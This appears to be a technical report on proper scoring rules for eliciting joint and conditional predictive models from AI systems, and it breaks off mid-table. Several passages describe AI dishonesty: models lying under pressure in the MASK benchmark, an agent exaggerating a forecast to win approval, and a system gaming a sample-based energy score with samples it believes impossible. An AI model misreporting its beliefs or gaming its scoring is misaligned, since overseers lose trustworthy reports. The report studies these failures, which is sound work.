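# Proper scoring rules for eliciting whole predictive models from AI systems

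## Scoring rules and what it means to report a whole predictive model

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a probability forecast based on the outcome that later occurs. Meteorologists use scoring rules to compare weather forecasts, economists use them to pay people for stating their beliefs, forecasting sites such as Metaculus use them to evaluate predictions, and engineers use them to train machine learning models. Roughly speaking, a rule is proper if a forecaster can do no better than to report the probability she believes.

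Most of the early theory concerned single events, such as rain tomorrow. An AI system's predictive model may contain far more than a list of single events can convey, including how events depend on each other and what would follow from different actions. The question is whether a scoring rule can reward such a system for honestly reporting the whole model. The single event is still the best place to begin, because it shows both the guarantee and its limits.

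### Scoring one event

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow has probability 0.7. Under the Brier score, her loss is the squared difference between her reported probability and the outcome, coded 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. If she reports 0.7, her loss is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, so her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.5, her loss is 0.25 whether or not it rains. If she reports 1, her loss is 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, so her expected loss is 0.30. For any report q, her expected loss is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², which is smallest when q = 0.7, the probability she believes.

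Absolute error does not encourage honest reports. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports q, her expected loss is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises. Her expected loss is 0.42 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports 1, so she does best by declaring rain certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the same fault in the linear score, which rewards a forecaster with the probability she placed on what happened. For a yes-or-no event, that reward is one minus the absolute error.

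The general definition needs only a little notation. Let Q be the forecaster's belief, P her report, and S(P, Q) the loss she expects when she reports P while believing Q. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it, a scoring rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. (Some authors, Gneiting and Raftery among them, treat scores as rewards and reverse the inequality.)

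The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper. It is 1 if the outcome that the forecaster rated more likely fails to occur, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 therefore can't reduce her expected loss below 0.30 by misreporting, but she has the same expected loss if she reports 0.51 or 1.

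Strict propriety determines which report is best, but not how the others rank. There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, one for each suitable strictly convex function, and they can rank inaccurate reports differently. If the true probability is 0.7, the Brier score slightly favours a report of 0.99 (expected loss 0.294) over a report of 0.4 (0.300). The log score strongly favours 0.4 (0.79) over 0.99 (1.39), because it heavily penalises near-certain reports that turn out wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such differences in how rules rank imperfect forecasters persist even with infinite data. The choice of rule therefore matters for any system whose model is only approximately right.

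The idea came from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to "hedge", or forecast something other than what they thought would occur. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart did best by reporting 0.3 every time. Her score was 0.42, twice the 0.21 above, because Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain.

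In 1956 John McCarthy gave what Waghmare and Ziegel regard as the first clear statement of propriety. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that the problem was how to pay a weatherman so that he tells his actual subjective probabilities and performs the costly experiments his client would want. The word "proper" apparently goes back to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Leonard Savage used proper scoring rules in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

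### What a whole model contains

Suppose a hospital has two power lines, and a forecaster gives each a 0.7 chance of holding through a storm. Each number determines a marginal distribution, which is the distribution of one variable taken alone. The joint distribution gives a probability to each of the four possible combinations of outcomes. The marginal distributions do not determine the joint distribution. If the lines fail independently, the hospital loses both with probability 0.09. If they hang from the same pylons and always fail together, the hospital loses both with probability 0.30. If they run through different valleys and the storm can strike only one valley, the hospital never loses both.

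Dependence is the information in the joint distribution that the marginal distributions leave out, and in this example it determines how likely the hospital is to lose power. Yet a Brier score applied to each line separately gives the honest forecaster the same expected total, 0.42, in all three cases. Even a rule that is strictly proper for each variable can therefore fail to reward a forecaster for correctly reporting how the variables are related.

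A joint distribution also describes only one situation. The hospital's engineers may want to know what happens in a milder storm, or if they shut one line down in advance. A predictive model covers such questions. It maps each situation to a joint distribution over what may happen in it, and the description of a situation can include an action someone takes.

Proper scoring rules extend easily to this case. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem for a situation X drawn at random and an outcome Y that follows it. A rule is strictly proper exactly when only a forecaster who reports the correct conditional distribution of Y in each situation gets the lowest average score. The theorem makes an exception for sets of situations that have probability zero, so the average score places no constraint on answers about situations that never arise. If the engineers never shut a line down, the system can say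 anything about what would happen if they did without affecting its average score.

A model may also contain claims about latent variables, which the person asking cannot observe. A system that predicts power failures might represent corrosion inside a cable that nobody will ever dig up. Two models can assign the same probability to every observable event but different probabilities to the corrosion. Any score computed only from the forecasts and outcomes of observable events will then be the same for both.

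The size of the report is a more practical difficulty. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. The probabilities must sum to 1, so a complete report of the joint distribution for just one situation needs 1,048,575 separate numbers, while the twenty marginal distributions need only twenty. With thirty variables, the joint distribution would need more than a billion.

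No system will write out such a table, so it has to report its model in some other form, such as samples, which are imagined outcomes drawn from the model. Weather centres already do this when they issue an ensemble, a set of alternative runs of a weather model, and Gneiting and Raftery note that a large class of proper scores is easy to compute from such forecasts. A thousand samples can estimate a probability of 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.015. Samples are much less useful for rare combinations, because one with probability 1 in 10,000 will be missing from a thousand samples about nine times in ten.

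The other option is for the system to answer queries, such as the probability that both lines hold, or that the second fails given that the first has failed. Queries can be directly about rare combinations, but the separate answers may not be consistent with each other. Suppose a system gives each line a 0.7 chance of holding and gives a 0.3 chance to both holding. No joint distribution fits these answers, since the chance of both holding must be at least 0.4. Someone who receives only the answers therefore has to ask whether a single model is behind them.

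### What the guarantee assumes

Propriety is a mathematical property of a scoring rule, and it guarantees honest reporting only under three assumptions. These are easy to overlook because weather forecasting nearly satisfies them.

One assumption is that the forecaster maximises its expected score or, in this report's terms, minimises its expected loss. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, includes this in the definition of a rational agent. People often don't behave this way. Paul J. Healy's course slides, *Beliefs*, show that honest reporting is optimal when the payment is one dollar minus the Brier score, but the derivation requires a risk-neutral forecaster. Someone who believes 0.7 but values money by its square root does best to report about 0.65, because a report closer to 0.5 narrows the gap between her possible payments. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* concludes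 more generally that one must know an agent's attitude to uncertainty before using a proper rule to learn its beliefs.

For an AI system, the assumption is partly that training pushes the system towards the reports with the best expected score. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved that one common way of rescaling rewards during training can shift the target away from the correct probabilities, even when the score is strictly proper.

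The assumption that the forecaster maximises its expected score also fails if it would accept a worse score to gain something else. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent whose report is scored and also determines whether something the agent wants is approved. Suppose approval requires a report of at least 0.8 and is worth 0.05 to an agent that believes 0.7. Raising the report to 0.8 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01, so the agent gains by exaggerating.

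The guarantee also assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. A rain forecast does not change the weather, but a published forecast that a bank will probably fail can start a run on the bank. Researchers call a forecast that affects its own outcome a performative prediction. The forecaster then has no fixed "true probability" to report or conceal, because the probability depends on what she reports.

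Finally, someone must see the outcome and record it correctly. Without a record, the report can't be scored. If the record is sometimes wrong, the best report is the probability of what the record will show, which may differ from the probability of the event.

A report of a whole predictive model tends to violate the last two assumptions. People want forecasts about actions so they can choose between the actions, and no outcome is observed for the latent variables.

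### Honesty and accuracy

A report is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes. Beliefs, and the reports based on them, are accurate to the extent that they match the world. A report can easily be honest but inaccurate, or accurate but dishonest. Suppose our forecaster believes 0.7, but on days like this it rains only 20% of the time. Her Brier score, where lower is better, will average 0.41 if she honestly reports 0.7 and 0.16 if she dishonestly reports 0.2. Her scores over the years therefore measure accuracy, and the dishonest report would score better. The Brier score encourages honesty only through her expectations beforehand. Because she believes 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.46 if she reports 0.2.

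This indirect route is often the only one available with AI systems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers usually have no precise, interpretable access to a system's beliefs. A training signal based on behaviour alone therefore cannot directly single out the answers the system believes.

Ye and colleagues formally split forecast error in a way that comes close to the distinction. Their system searches news articles and then forecasts an event. They compare its report with two ideal forecasts, one based on all the evidence available on that date and one based only on the evidence the system gathered. The information gap is the distance between the two ideals, and the reporting gap is the distance from the second ideal to the report. Under a strictly proper score, the report's expected shortfall from the first ideal is the sum of the two gaps.

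For example, suppose that the gathered articles support a probability of 0.7, that the full archive would support 0.9 in half of such cases and 0.5 in the other half, and that the system reports 0.6. Under the binary Brier score, the information gap is 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.01, so the average shortfall is their sum, 0.05. The reporting gap compares the report with the best conclusion from the gathered evidence, so it can result from honestly reported bad reasoning as well as from dishonesty.

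Testing honesty separately requires an independent measure of what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured belief by asking each language model about the same fact under different conditions. In one prompt, they pressured the model to say something false, for instance in a press statement. In others, they asked about the fact neutrally, several times, and counted consistent answers as the model's belief. They counted a lie when the statement under pressure contradicted that belief, and they judged accuracy by comparing the belief with the known truth.

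Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples, and no model whose results they display was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The correlations show that, in that generation, making models more accurate did not make them more honest. The method depends on a model's answers without pressure being sincere. A model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would count as honest but inaccurate.

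## Theorems on eliciting a joint distribution

Separate scores for the hospital's two power lines gave the forecaster no reason to report correctly how likely the lines are to fail together. A score for the joint distribution can give her one. To compare such scores, suppose a forecaster believes that two variables, each either 0 or 1, are always equal, and that 0 and 1 are equally likely. Her joint distribution gives probability 1/2 to (0,0) and 1/2 to (1,1). She could instead falsely report that the variables are independent, which would give probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations.

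Both reports have the same marginal distributions, so the forecaster expects separate Brier scores to total 0.50 for either report. *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2025) notes that other scores for single variables have the same defect.

### Where proper scoring rules come from

The definition of a proper scoring rule stays the same when the outcome is a combination of values. A theorem of Gneiting and Raftery characterises all proper rules that are "regular", a mild condition that excludes certain infinite scores. In the version that Waghmare and Ziegel give for losses, a regular rule is proper exactly when it has the form

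S(P, y) = H(P) + h_P(y) − E_P[h_P(Y)],

where P is the report, y is the outcome, E_P is the average over outcomes Y drawn from P, and H is a concave function.

The function H is the rule's entropy. H(P) is the loss that a forecaster expects if she believes P and reports it. Concavity means that a mixture of two distributions has at least as much entropy as the corresponding average of their entropies. The function h_P is a supergradient of H at P. It assigns a number to each outcome in such a way that, for every distribution Q,

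H(Q) ≤ H(P) + E_Q[h_P(Y)] − E_P[h_P(Y)].

The right-hand side is linear in Q, touches H at P, and is never below H, like a tangent line on top of an arch. The rule is strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave, meaning that a mixture of two different distributions always has more entropy than the average of their entropies.

For a single event with probability p, the entropy of the Brier score is p(1 − p), an arch that is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. A forecaster who reports q chooses the tangent line to the arch at q. The line's height is (1 − q)² at p = 1, which is her loss if the event happens, and q² at p = 0, which is her loss if it doesn't. Its height at the probability she believes is her expected loss. If she believes 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives her an expected loss of 0.21, and any other report gives a higher one because its tangent is higher at 0.7.

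The general proof uses the same picture. If a rule has the stated form, the left-hand side of the inequality is the expected loss from reporting honestly, and the right-hand side is the expected loss from reporting P while believing Q, so honesty never gives a higher expected loss. Conversely, under any regular proper rule, the expected loss from a fixed report is linear in the belief. The expected loss from honesty at each belief is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave in the belief.

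The theorem also applies to joint distributions, because it does not require an outcome to be a single number. Any strictly concave function of the joint distribution, with its supergradients, gives a strictly proper scoring rule for the entire distribution. The difficulty is finding a rule that people can compute and that penalises the errors they care about.

### Scores for several variables

The joint log score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the reported probability or density of the combination that occurred. In the example, a forecaster always loses −log(1/2) = 0.693 if she reports honestly and −log(1/4) = 1.386 if she reports independence. Frongillo and Waggoner (2024) give a one-line proof in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* that the log score is strictly proper. The extra loss a forecaster expects from reporting P instead of her belief Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between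 them, which is zero if P = Q and positive otherwise. If P has the right marginal distributions but treats the variables as independent, this divergence equals their mutual information, a standard measure of dependence, which in the example is 0.693 nats, or one bit.

The joint Brier score adds up squared errors over all the combinations:

S(P, y) = Σ_c (1{y = c} − p(c))²,

where 1{y = c} is 1 for the combination that occurred and 0 for the others. The honest report loses 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and the independent report loses 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. This score is strictly proper too.

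Neither score takes any account of how close a forecast came. If the outcome is a temperature, a forecaster who was certain of 20 degrees loses as much when it turns out to be 21 as when it turns out to be 35. The CRPS, for a forecast of one number, does depend on distance. It is the Brier score for the event "the value is at most t", integrated over every threshold t. Gneiting and Raftery extended it to several numbers with the energy score:

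S(P, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β.

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the report, the bars denote Euclidean distance, and β is an exponent between 0 and 2. The first term penalises draws that are far from the outcome. The second rewards spread, and without this term the forecaster would do best to report a single point. The energy score is strictly proper for all distributions under which ‖X‖^β has a finite mean. With one variable and β = 1, it is the CRPS.

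Suppose β = 1 in the example and (0,0) occurs. Under the honest report, a draw is at distance 0 or √2 from the outcome, so the first term, the average distance, is 0.707. Two draws from the report are also 0.707 apart on average, so the score is 0.707 − 0.354 = 0.354. Under the independent report, the distances are 0, 1, 1 and √2, which average 0.854, and the score is 0.854 − 0.427 = 0.427. Both scores are the same if (1,1) occurs.

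The energy score belongs to the family of kernel scores, which replace the distance with a more general function h:

S(P, y) = E h(X, y) − ½ E h(X, X′).

The function h must be symmetric, non-negative and conditionally negative definite. The last condition means that Σ a_i a_j h(x_i, x_j) ≤ 0 for any points x_i and any weights a_i that sum to zero. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that every such score is proper. A score of this kind is strictly proper if the corresponding expression for the difference between two distributions is zero only when they are the same.

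Without that condition on h, the score can fail to detect dependence between variables. Replacing straight-line distance with city-block distance, the sum of the absolute differences in each variable, while keeping β = 1 turns the energy score into the sum of the separate CRPS values. The honest and independent reports then tie at 0.50. Waghmare and Ziegel list this case among the strictly proper variants of the energy score, but the tie shows that it isn't strictly proper.

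The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in 2015, is about dependence specifically. It compares the forecast and actual differences between pairs of variables:

S(P, y) = Σ w_ij (|y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p)²,

with non-negative weights w_ij and a positive exponent p. In the example, with a total weight of 1 on the only pair, the honest forecaster predicts a difference of 0 and loses nothing. The independent report predicts an average difference of 0.5 and loses 0.25. But a forecaster who reports that both variables are always 0 also predicts no difference, and she loses nothing either. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. Pic and colleagues describe the general form of this fault: the score does not change if a forecast is wrong by the same amount in every variable.

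The table gives the loss the forecaster expects from each of four reports when she believes the variables are always equal. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Report | Separate Brier scores, added | Joint log | Joint Brier | Energy (β = 1) | Variogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal, 0 and 1 equally likely (her belief) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.354 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.50 | 1.386 | 0.75 | 0.427 | 0.25 |
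| Always different, each order equally likely | 0.50 | infinite | 1.50 | 0.646 | 1 |
| Both always 0 | 1.00 | infinite | 1.00 | 0.707 | 0 |

All three strictly proper scores rank the honest report first, but they order the other reports differently. The joint Brier score ranks "both always 0" above "always different", and the energy score ranks them the other way round.

Pic and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of proper scores is proper, and that it is strictly proper if at least one score with positive weight is. A sum can also be strictly proper when none of its scores is. In the table, the separate Brier scores tie in the first three rows and the variogram score ties in the first and last, but their sum is lowest only for the honest report. This sum is strictly proper for any two yes-or-no variables, because the two marginal probabilities and the probability that the variables differ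 determine the whole joint distribution.

With three variables, the same combination fails. Suppose the first two are independent coin flips and the third is 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of the variables determine the third, but each pair is distributed like two independent coin flips. A report of three independent coin flips therefore gets the same score as the true distribution under any score that depends only on pairs.

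For systems that report samples, Waghmare and Ziegel give an unbiased estimate of a kernel score: the average of h between the samples and the outcome, minus half the average of h between different samples. The estimate assumes that the system draws its samples independently from its model, and a system that chooses them deliberately can exploit it. Suppose the system believes that (0,0) and (1,1) are equally likely and may submit two samples, which are scored by the energy score with β = 1. Honest random draws give an expected loss of 0.354. If the system instead always submits (0,1) and (1,0), which it considers impossible, each is at distance 1 from the outcome and they are √2 apart, so its loss falls to 1 − 0.707 = 0.293. To prevent this, the scorer can treat the submitted samples as the forecast itself and compute its exact energy score, which here is 0.646 for the false pair and 0.354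 for (0,0) and (1,1). Alternatively, the scorer can run the sampling.

Strict propriety also does not imply that a false report will score much worse than the true one. For forecasts of one number, Waghmare and Ziegel cite a theorem of Brehmer and Strokorb that, under weak conditions on a proper score, any distribution has another whose extreme values behave differently but whose expected score is as close as one likes to that of the first. Simulations are needed to estimate how often a score can detect wrong dependence with limited data.

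### Scoring one step at a time

The joint log score for twenty yes-or-no variables depends on only one of the 1,048,576 probabilities in the joint distribution, the one assigned to the outcome that occurred. But a scorer can't wait for the outcome and then ask for that probability alone, because the system could always answer 1. The scorer needs some assurance that all the probabilities would sum to 1.

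The chain rule of probability provides it. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first value, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log p(x₁, …, x_n) = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1}).

The system forecasts the first variable, sees its value, forecasts the second, and continues. Each forecast of a yes-or-no variable is one number, the probability of "yes", so twenty numbers are enough to compute the joint log score exactly for twenty such variables. In the two-variable example, the honest forecaster loses 0.693 on the first variable and nothing on the second, because she has seen the first and knows the second is the same. A forecaster who reports independence loses 0.693 on each. These totals match the joint scores in the table.

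The method also works with scores other than the log score. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) notes that the scorer can use a different rule at each step and can choose it based on the earlier outcomes. If every step's rule is strictly proper, so is the total. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (2021) states the corresponding theorem for time series forecasts. With Brier scores, the honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25 on the first variable and 0 on the second, while the independent report receives a penalty of 0.25 on each. The order of the variables can affect the total Brier score but not the total log score.

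A single long sequence can also be enough to identify the true model from a finite list. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* gives conditions under which the true model's expected lead in total score grows in proportion to the number of steps n, while random fluctuations grow only slightly faster than √n. The true model then eventually has the lowest total score with probability 1.

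Step-by-step scoring elicits the joint distribution obtained by multiplying the successive forecasts. If the system learns something from outside the sequence along the way, this product may differ from the joint distribution it believed at the start. The method also requires that the system see each value before it forecasts the next.

### Random spot checks

Questioners often want to ask about particular combinations, in no particular order. They can then choose one question at random and score only that answer. The mathematical basis is a lemma in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025). The lemma assigns each event in an infinite list a strictly proper score, scaled so that the score for the nth event is at most 2⁻ⁿ, which keeps the total finite. The expected total is the sum of the expected scores, so a forecaster minimises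 it by minimising each expected score, which requires an honest answer about each event.

Schervish and colleagues cover a joint distribution over several numbers by using events of the form "the first variable is at most r₁, the second is at most r₂, and so on", with rational thresholds. There are infinitely many such events, but they can be listed one after another, and their probabilities determine the entire distribution.

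Random selection has the same effect as these shrinking weights. If the questioner selects event n with probability w_n, the system's expected loss is the sum over n of w_n times the expected score of its nth answer. The system minimizes this loss only by answering honestly on every question that has some chance of selection. It has to answer only the questions it receives, so it never needs to write out its model.

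In the two-variable example, three questions are enough: whether the first variable is 1, whether the second is 1, and whether both are. An honest forecaster answers 0.5 to all three, while one who pretends the variables are independent answers 0.25 to the last. If the questioner picks one of the three at random with equal probability and uses the Brier score, the forecaster's expected loss is 0.250 for honest answers and 0.271 for pretending independence.

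The incentive to answer each question honestly shrinks as the number of questions grows. For twenty yes-or-no variables, the questioner could ask whether all the variables in a given group are 1. There are 1,048,575 such groups, and the answers together determine the joint distribution. If the questioner is equally likely to ask about each group, misstating one answer by 0.25 adds only about 0.00000006 to the expected loss. Honesty is still optimal under the theorem, but with imperfect training, so small a difference could easily have no effect. A lie that changes many answers, such as pretending that all the variables are independent, adds correspondingly more to the expected loss.

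Spot checks fail completely for anything that the possible questions leave undetermined. If the questioner asks only about pairs of variables, a system can conceal how the three variables in the coin example are related. Spot checks also fail if the system can tell which of its answers the questioner will score, because it then has no reason to be honest in the others.

The method can also fail for a more technical reason, but only when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. It assumes that the probability that at least one of an infinite sequence of non-overlapping events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti's theory of subjective probability does not require a rational person's probabilities to satisfy this. Schervish and colleagues describe a forecaster who places some probability just below 0.5, so that all of it lies in every interval immediately below 0.5, however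 short, but none of it lies at any single point. Her answers about "at most r" would be the same if that probability were exactly at 0.5. A second round of questions about "less than 0.5" can reveal the difference, but even then the answers don't determine the probabilities of some infinite unions of events.

Scoring also discourages inconsistent answers. Schervish and colleagues recount that de Finetti showed forecasts fit some probability distribution exactly when no other set of forecasts is certain to get a better total Brier score. The system in the earlier example gave each power line a 0.7 chance of holding and gave both a 0.3 chance. If it had answered 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 instead, its total score would have been lower (better) by at least 0.003 whatever happened to the lines.

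No scoring rule can elicit the covariance of two variables, a measure of how strongly they are related, from a single reported number. The covariance is the average of the variables' product minus the product of their averages. Frongillo and Waggoner explain that a score can elicit a quantity only if mixing two distributions that share a value of that quantity always preserves the value. An example from Schervish and colleagues shows that covariance fails this test. One expert thinks that events A and B are independent with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2. Another thinks they are independent with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8. In an equal mixture of their distributions, A has probability 0.5 overall but 0.56 if B happens. The covariance is zero for each expert and 0.03 for the mixture. The questioner can instead ask for the probabilities of A, of B and of both happening, and compute the covariance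 from the answers.

### Answers for every situation

For a whole predictive model, the relevant result is Waghmare and Ziegel's theorem on conditional distributions. To put it in symbols, let X be the situation, Y the outcome, and Pˣ the distribution that the system reports for situation x. A rule S is strictly proper if and only if, for every random pair X and Y, the average score E[S(P^X, Y)] is lowest exactly when Pˣ is the true conditional distribution of Y for almost every x. (The theorem requires some technical conditions on the spaces of situations and outcomes.)

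The proof uses the fact that the average score is the expected score within each situation, averaged over situations. If S is strictly proper, only the true conditional distribution minimises the expected score within a situation. The converse follows from the case where only one situation occurs, because the statement then becomes the definition of a strictly proper rule.

Y can combine many variables, so one strictly proper joint score, averaged over situations, can in principle elicit an entire predictive model of observable events. It can't elicit predictions for situations that never arise, such as a shutdown of the power line that the engineers always left on. Rare situations can also be a problem.

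Suppose two variables are always equal when a machine is running normally and independent when it is under maintenance. A system has learned this but reports "always equal" for both conditions. Under the joint Brier score, the false report raises the expected loss by 0.25 when maintenance occurs. If maintenance occurs 1% of the time, the overall increase is 0.0025. Under the log score, the expected loss is infinite if maintenance has any positive probability, because the false report gives probability zero to combinations that can happen during maintenance. If maintenance never occurs, neither score gives the system an incentive to report the maintenance case truthfully.

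When situations vary continuously, each exact one, such as a temperature of exactly 20 degrees, may have probability zero. The theorem then constrains the answers only over ranges of temperature, so a system could give an absurd answer at an isolated point without affecting its average score.

If the system commits to its answers in advance, its incentive to report honestly about a situation depends on how likely it thinks that situation is. A system convinced that the engineers will never shut down a power line expects to lose nothing by misreporting what a shutdown would do, even if the engineers are planning one. If the incentive comes from training, it depends on how often the situation appears in the training data. In both cases, the incentive is weakest for actions that nobody is likely to try.

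### When the belief is a set of distributions

The theorems so far assume that the forecaster believes one particular joint distribution, but her belief may be less definite. Suppose she is sure that each of two variables is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but thinks the chance that they are equal could be anything from 0.5 to 1. Her belief is a set of distributions, ranging from independence to perfect agreement. Philosophers and statisticians call such a belief imprecise.

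In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) study whether a scoring rule can reward a forecaster for reporting the whole set of distributions she considers plausible. They call a rule proper if, under every distribution in her set, the honest report has an expected score at least as good as any other report. The rule is strictly proper if the honest report's expected score is also strictly better under at least one of those distributions. They prove that no strictly proper rule exists, and that any proper rule must give every report the same score.

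The reason is clear for a totally ignorant forecaster, whose set contains every distribution. Reporting total ignorance must score at least as well for her as any other report under every distribution, including those that are certain of one outcome. It must therefore score at least as well as any other report whatever happens. A forecaster with a definite belief could also report total ignorance. To give her no incentive to do so, the rule must score her true report just as well, so the two reports must get the same score on every outcome she thinks possible.

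Singh and colleagues cite similar results proved earlier by Seidenfeld and co-authors (2012), Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2015), and Schoenfield (2017). According to Singh and colleagues, Seidenfeld and co-authors showed that a rule must either weaken the incentive for honesty or allow more precise forecasts to dominate some imprecise ones. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler warned that the resulting compromises can reward false precision.

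Schervish and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion on a different question. They apply an ordinary strictly proper score to precise forecasts and ask which ones a person would accept if her belief is imprecise, meaning that it is a set of distributions. The answer depends on how she makes decisions. If she accepts any forecast that is best under at least one distribution in the set, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the members of the set. If she rejects a forecast only when a single alternative is better under every distribution in the set, she also accepts mixtures of the members and limiting cases. If she minimises her worst expected loss, she accepts only one forecast, which depends on the score. Suppose she puts the chance that the variables are equal between 0.5 and 1. She would report 0.5 under the Brier score, just like someone certain that the variables are independent,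 and 0.577 under another strictly proper score in the same paper.

Including mixtures can distort a belief about dependence. If the set contains only the two experts' distributions, A and B are independent under every member, but not under a mixture of the two. Schervish and colleagues therefore prefer the decision rule that recovers the exact set. But their result does not give the forecaster an incentive to disclose that set. It consists of all the forecasts she would be willing to submit, and she is scored only on the one she submits.

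Singh and colleagues propose involving the person who will use the forecast. This decision maker must turn a set of distributions into a single action, perhaps by averaging the expected benefit over the set or by considering the worst case. He tells the forecaster in advance how he will do this, then pays her a fixed fee plus a share of the benefit from his action. The payment is a reward, so higher is better here. The forecaster uses his method to evaluate her own prospects, which removes her indecision. Honest reporting is then optimal, but other reports may be equally good. If the decision maker announces that he will average the two ends of her range, reporting 0.5 to 1 leads to the same action as reporting exactly 0.75.

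To break the tie, he announces only a probability distribution over possible weights for the two ends, and draws the actual weights after she reports. He might put all the weight on the lower end, all of it on the upper end, or split it between them. Reporting a flat 0.75 would then usually lead him to an action that is wrong given her beliefs, whereas reporting her true range leads him to the right one whatever the weights. Singh and colleagues prove that this randomised rule is strictly proper if every choice of weights is possible.

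The proof assumes that the forecaster adopts the decision maker's weights when she evaluates her own payment. An AI system that handled its uncertainty differently would have different incentives. Singh and colleagues also treat two sets as equivalent if they have the same mixtures, so the rule cannot elicit the experts' shared judgement that A and B are independent. The payment depends on the report only through the action it leads to, so strict propriety requires different beliefs to have different best actions. Singh and colleagues describe a finite list of actions, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so no finite list can meet this requirement. A hospital that can only keep a power line running or shut it down could use the payment scheme to learn which action the forecaster's belief favours, but not the belief itself.

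## Theorems on forecasts of curves, paths and fields

If a forecast of tomorrow's temperature covers the whole day, the outcome is a curve. A storm track is a path, and a map of air pressure is a field, with a value at every point. Each of these outcomes is a function, and describing one exactly can take infinitely many numbers. The log score doesn't work for such outcomes, and other scores need new proofs.

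Suppose two forecasters agree that the temperature at each hour tomorrow has a normal distribution with mean 3 °C and standard deviation 3 °C. One assumes the temperature will stay constant all day, while the other assumes the hourly temperatures are independent. Both give a 16% chance of frost at any particular hour, but the chance of frost in at least one of the 24 hours is 16% under the constant forecast and 98% under the independent one.

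Any score computed hour by hour and then summed has the same expected total for both forecasts. Researchers still train models with such scores. *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* (2026), which concerns simplified models of chaotic systems, computes the energy score separately at each lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks) and averages the results. That loss is sensitive to dependence between variables at one moment but not to dependence between moments. A model that builds its path by repeating one random step has less freedom to get dependence between moments wrong, because the step relates each value to the next.

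### Why the log score breaks down

The log score needs a probability density, which is probability per unit of volume, but spaces of curves have no suitable volume. Hayati, Fukumizu and Parvardeh (2020), in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Probability Measures and its Applications*, point out that an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space of functions with distances and angles) has no measure that is positive, finite on small regions, and unchanged when a region moves. A ball of radius 1 has room for infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4. These small balls would all have the same positive volume, so the large ball's volume would be infinite.

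A scorer could instead read the curve at n equally spaced times and apply the joint log score to the readings. The trouble then appears as n grows. Take Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent and normal, with variance proportional to the interval's length. A forecaster believes that the variance over a day is 1 but reports 1.01. Each of the n changes has variance 1/n under her belief and 1.01/n under her report, so her expected extra loss per step is

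½(1/1.01 − 1 + ln 1.01) ≈ 0.0000247.

The length of the step cancels out, so the total is 0.0000247n, which grows without limit as the number of steps, n, increases. With 1,000 steps, the false report still gets the better score about 45% of the time. With a million steps, it does so on about one day in 5,000.

On an infinitely fine grid, a single path would be enough to distinguish her belief from her report, because the sum of the squared changes approaches 1 under her belief and 1.01 under her report. This is an example of the Feldman–Hájek theorem, which *Entropic regularization of Wasserstein distance between infinite-dimensional Gaussian measures and Gaussian processes* (2020) reviews. The theorem is that two Gaussian distributions on a Hilbert space either assign probability zero to the same events or are mutually singular, meaning that some event has probability one under one distribution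 and zero under the other.

Perfect discrimination ruins the comparison of imperfect forecasts. The table shows the expected extra log loss from three errors. In the last, the forecaster reports the right variance but leaves out a steady upward drift that she believes will add 3 to the path by the end of the day, when the standard deviation is 1.

| Error in the report | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | Limit |
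|---|---|---|---|---|
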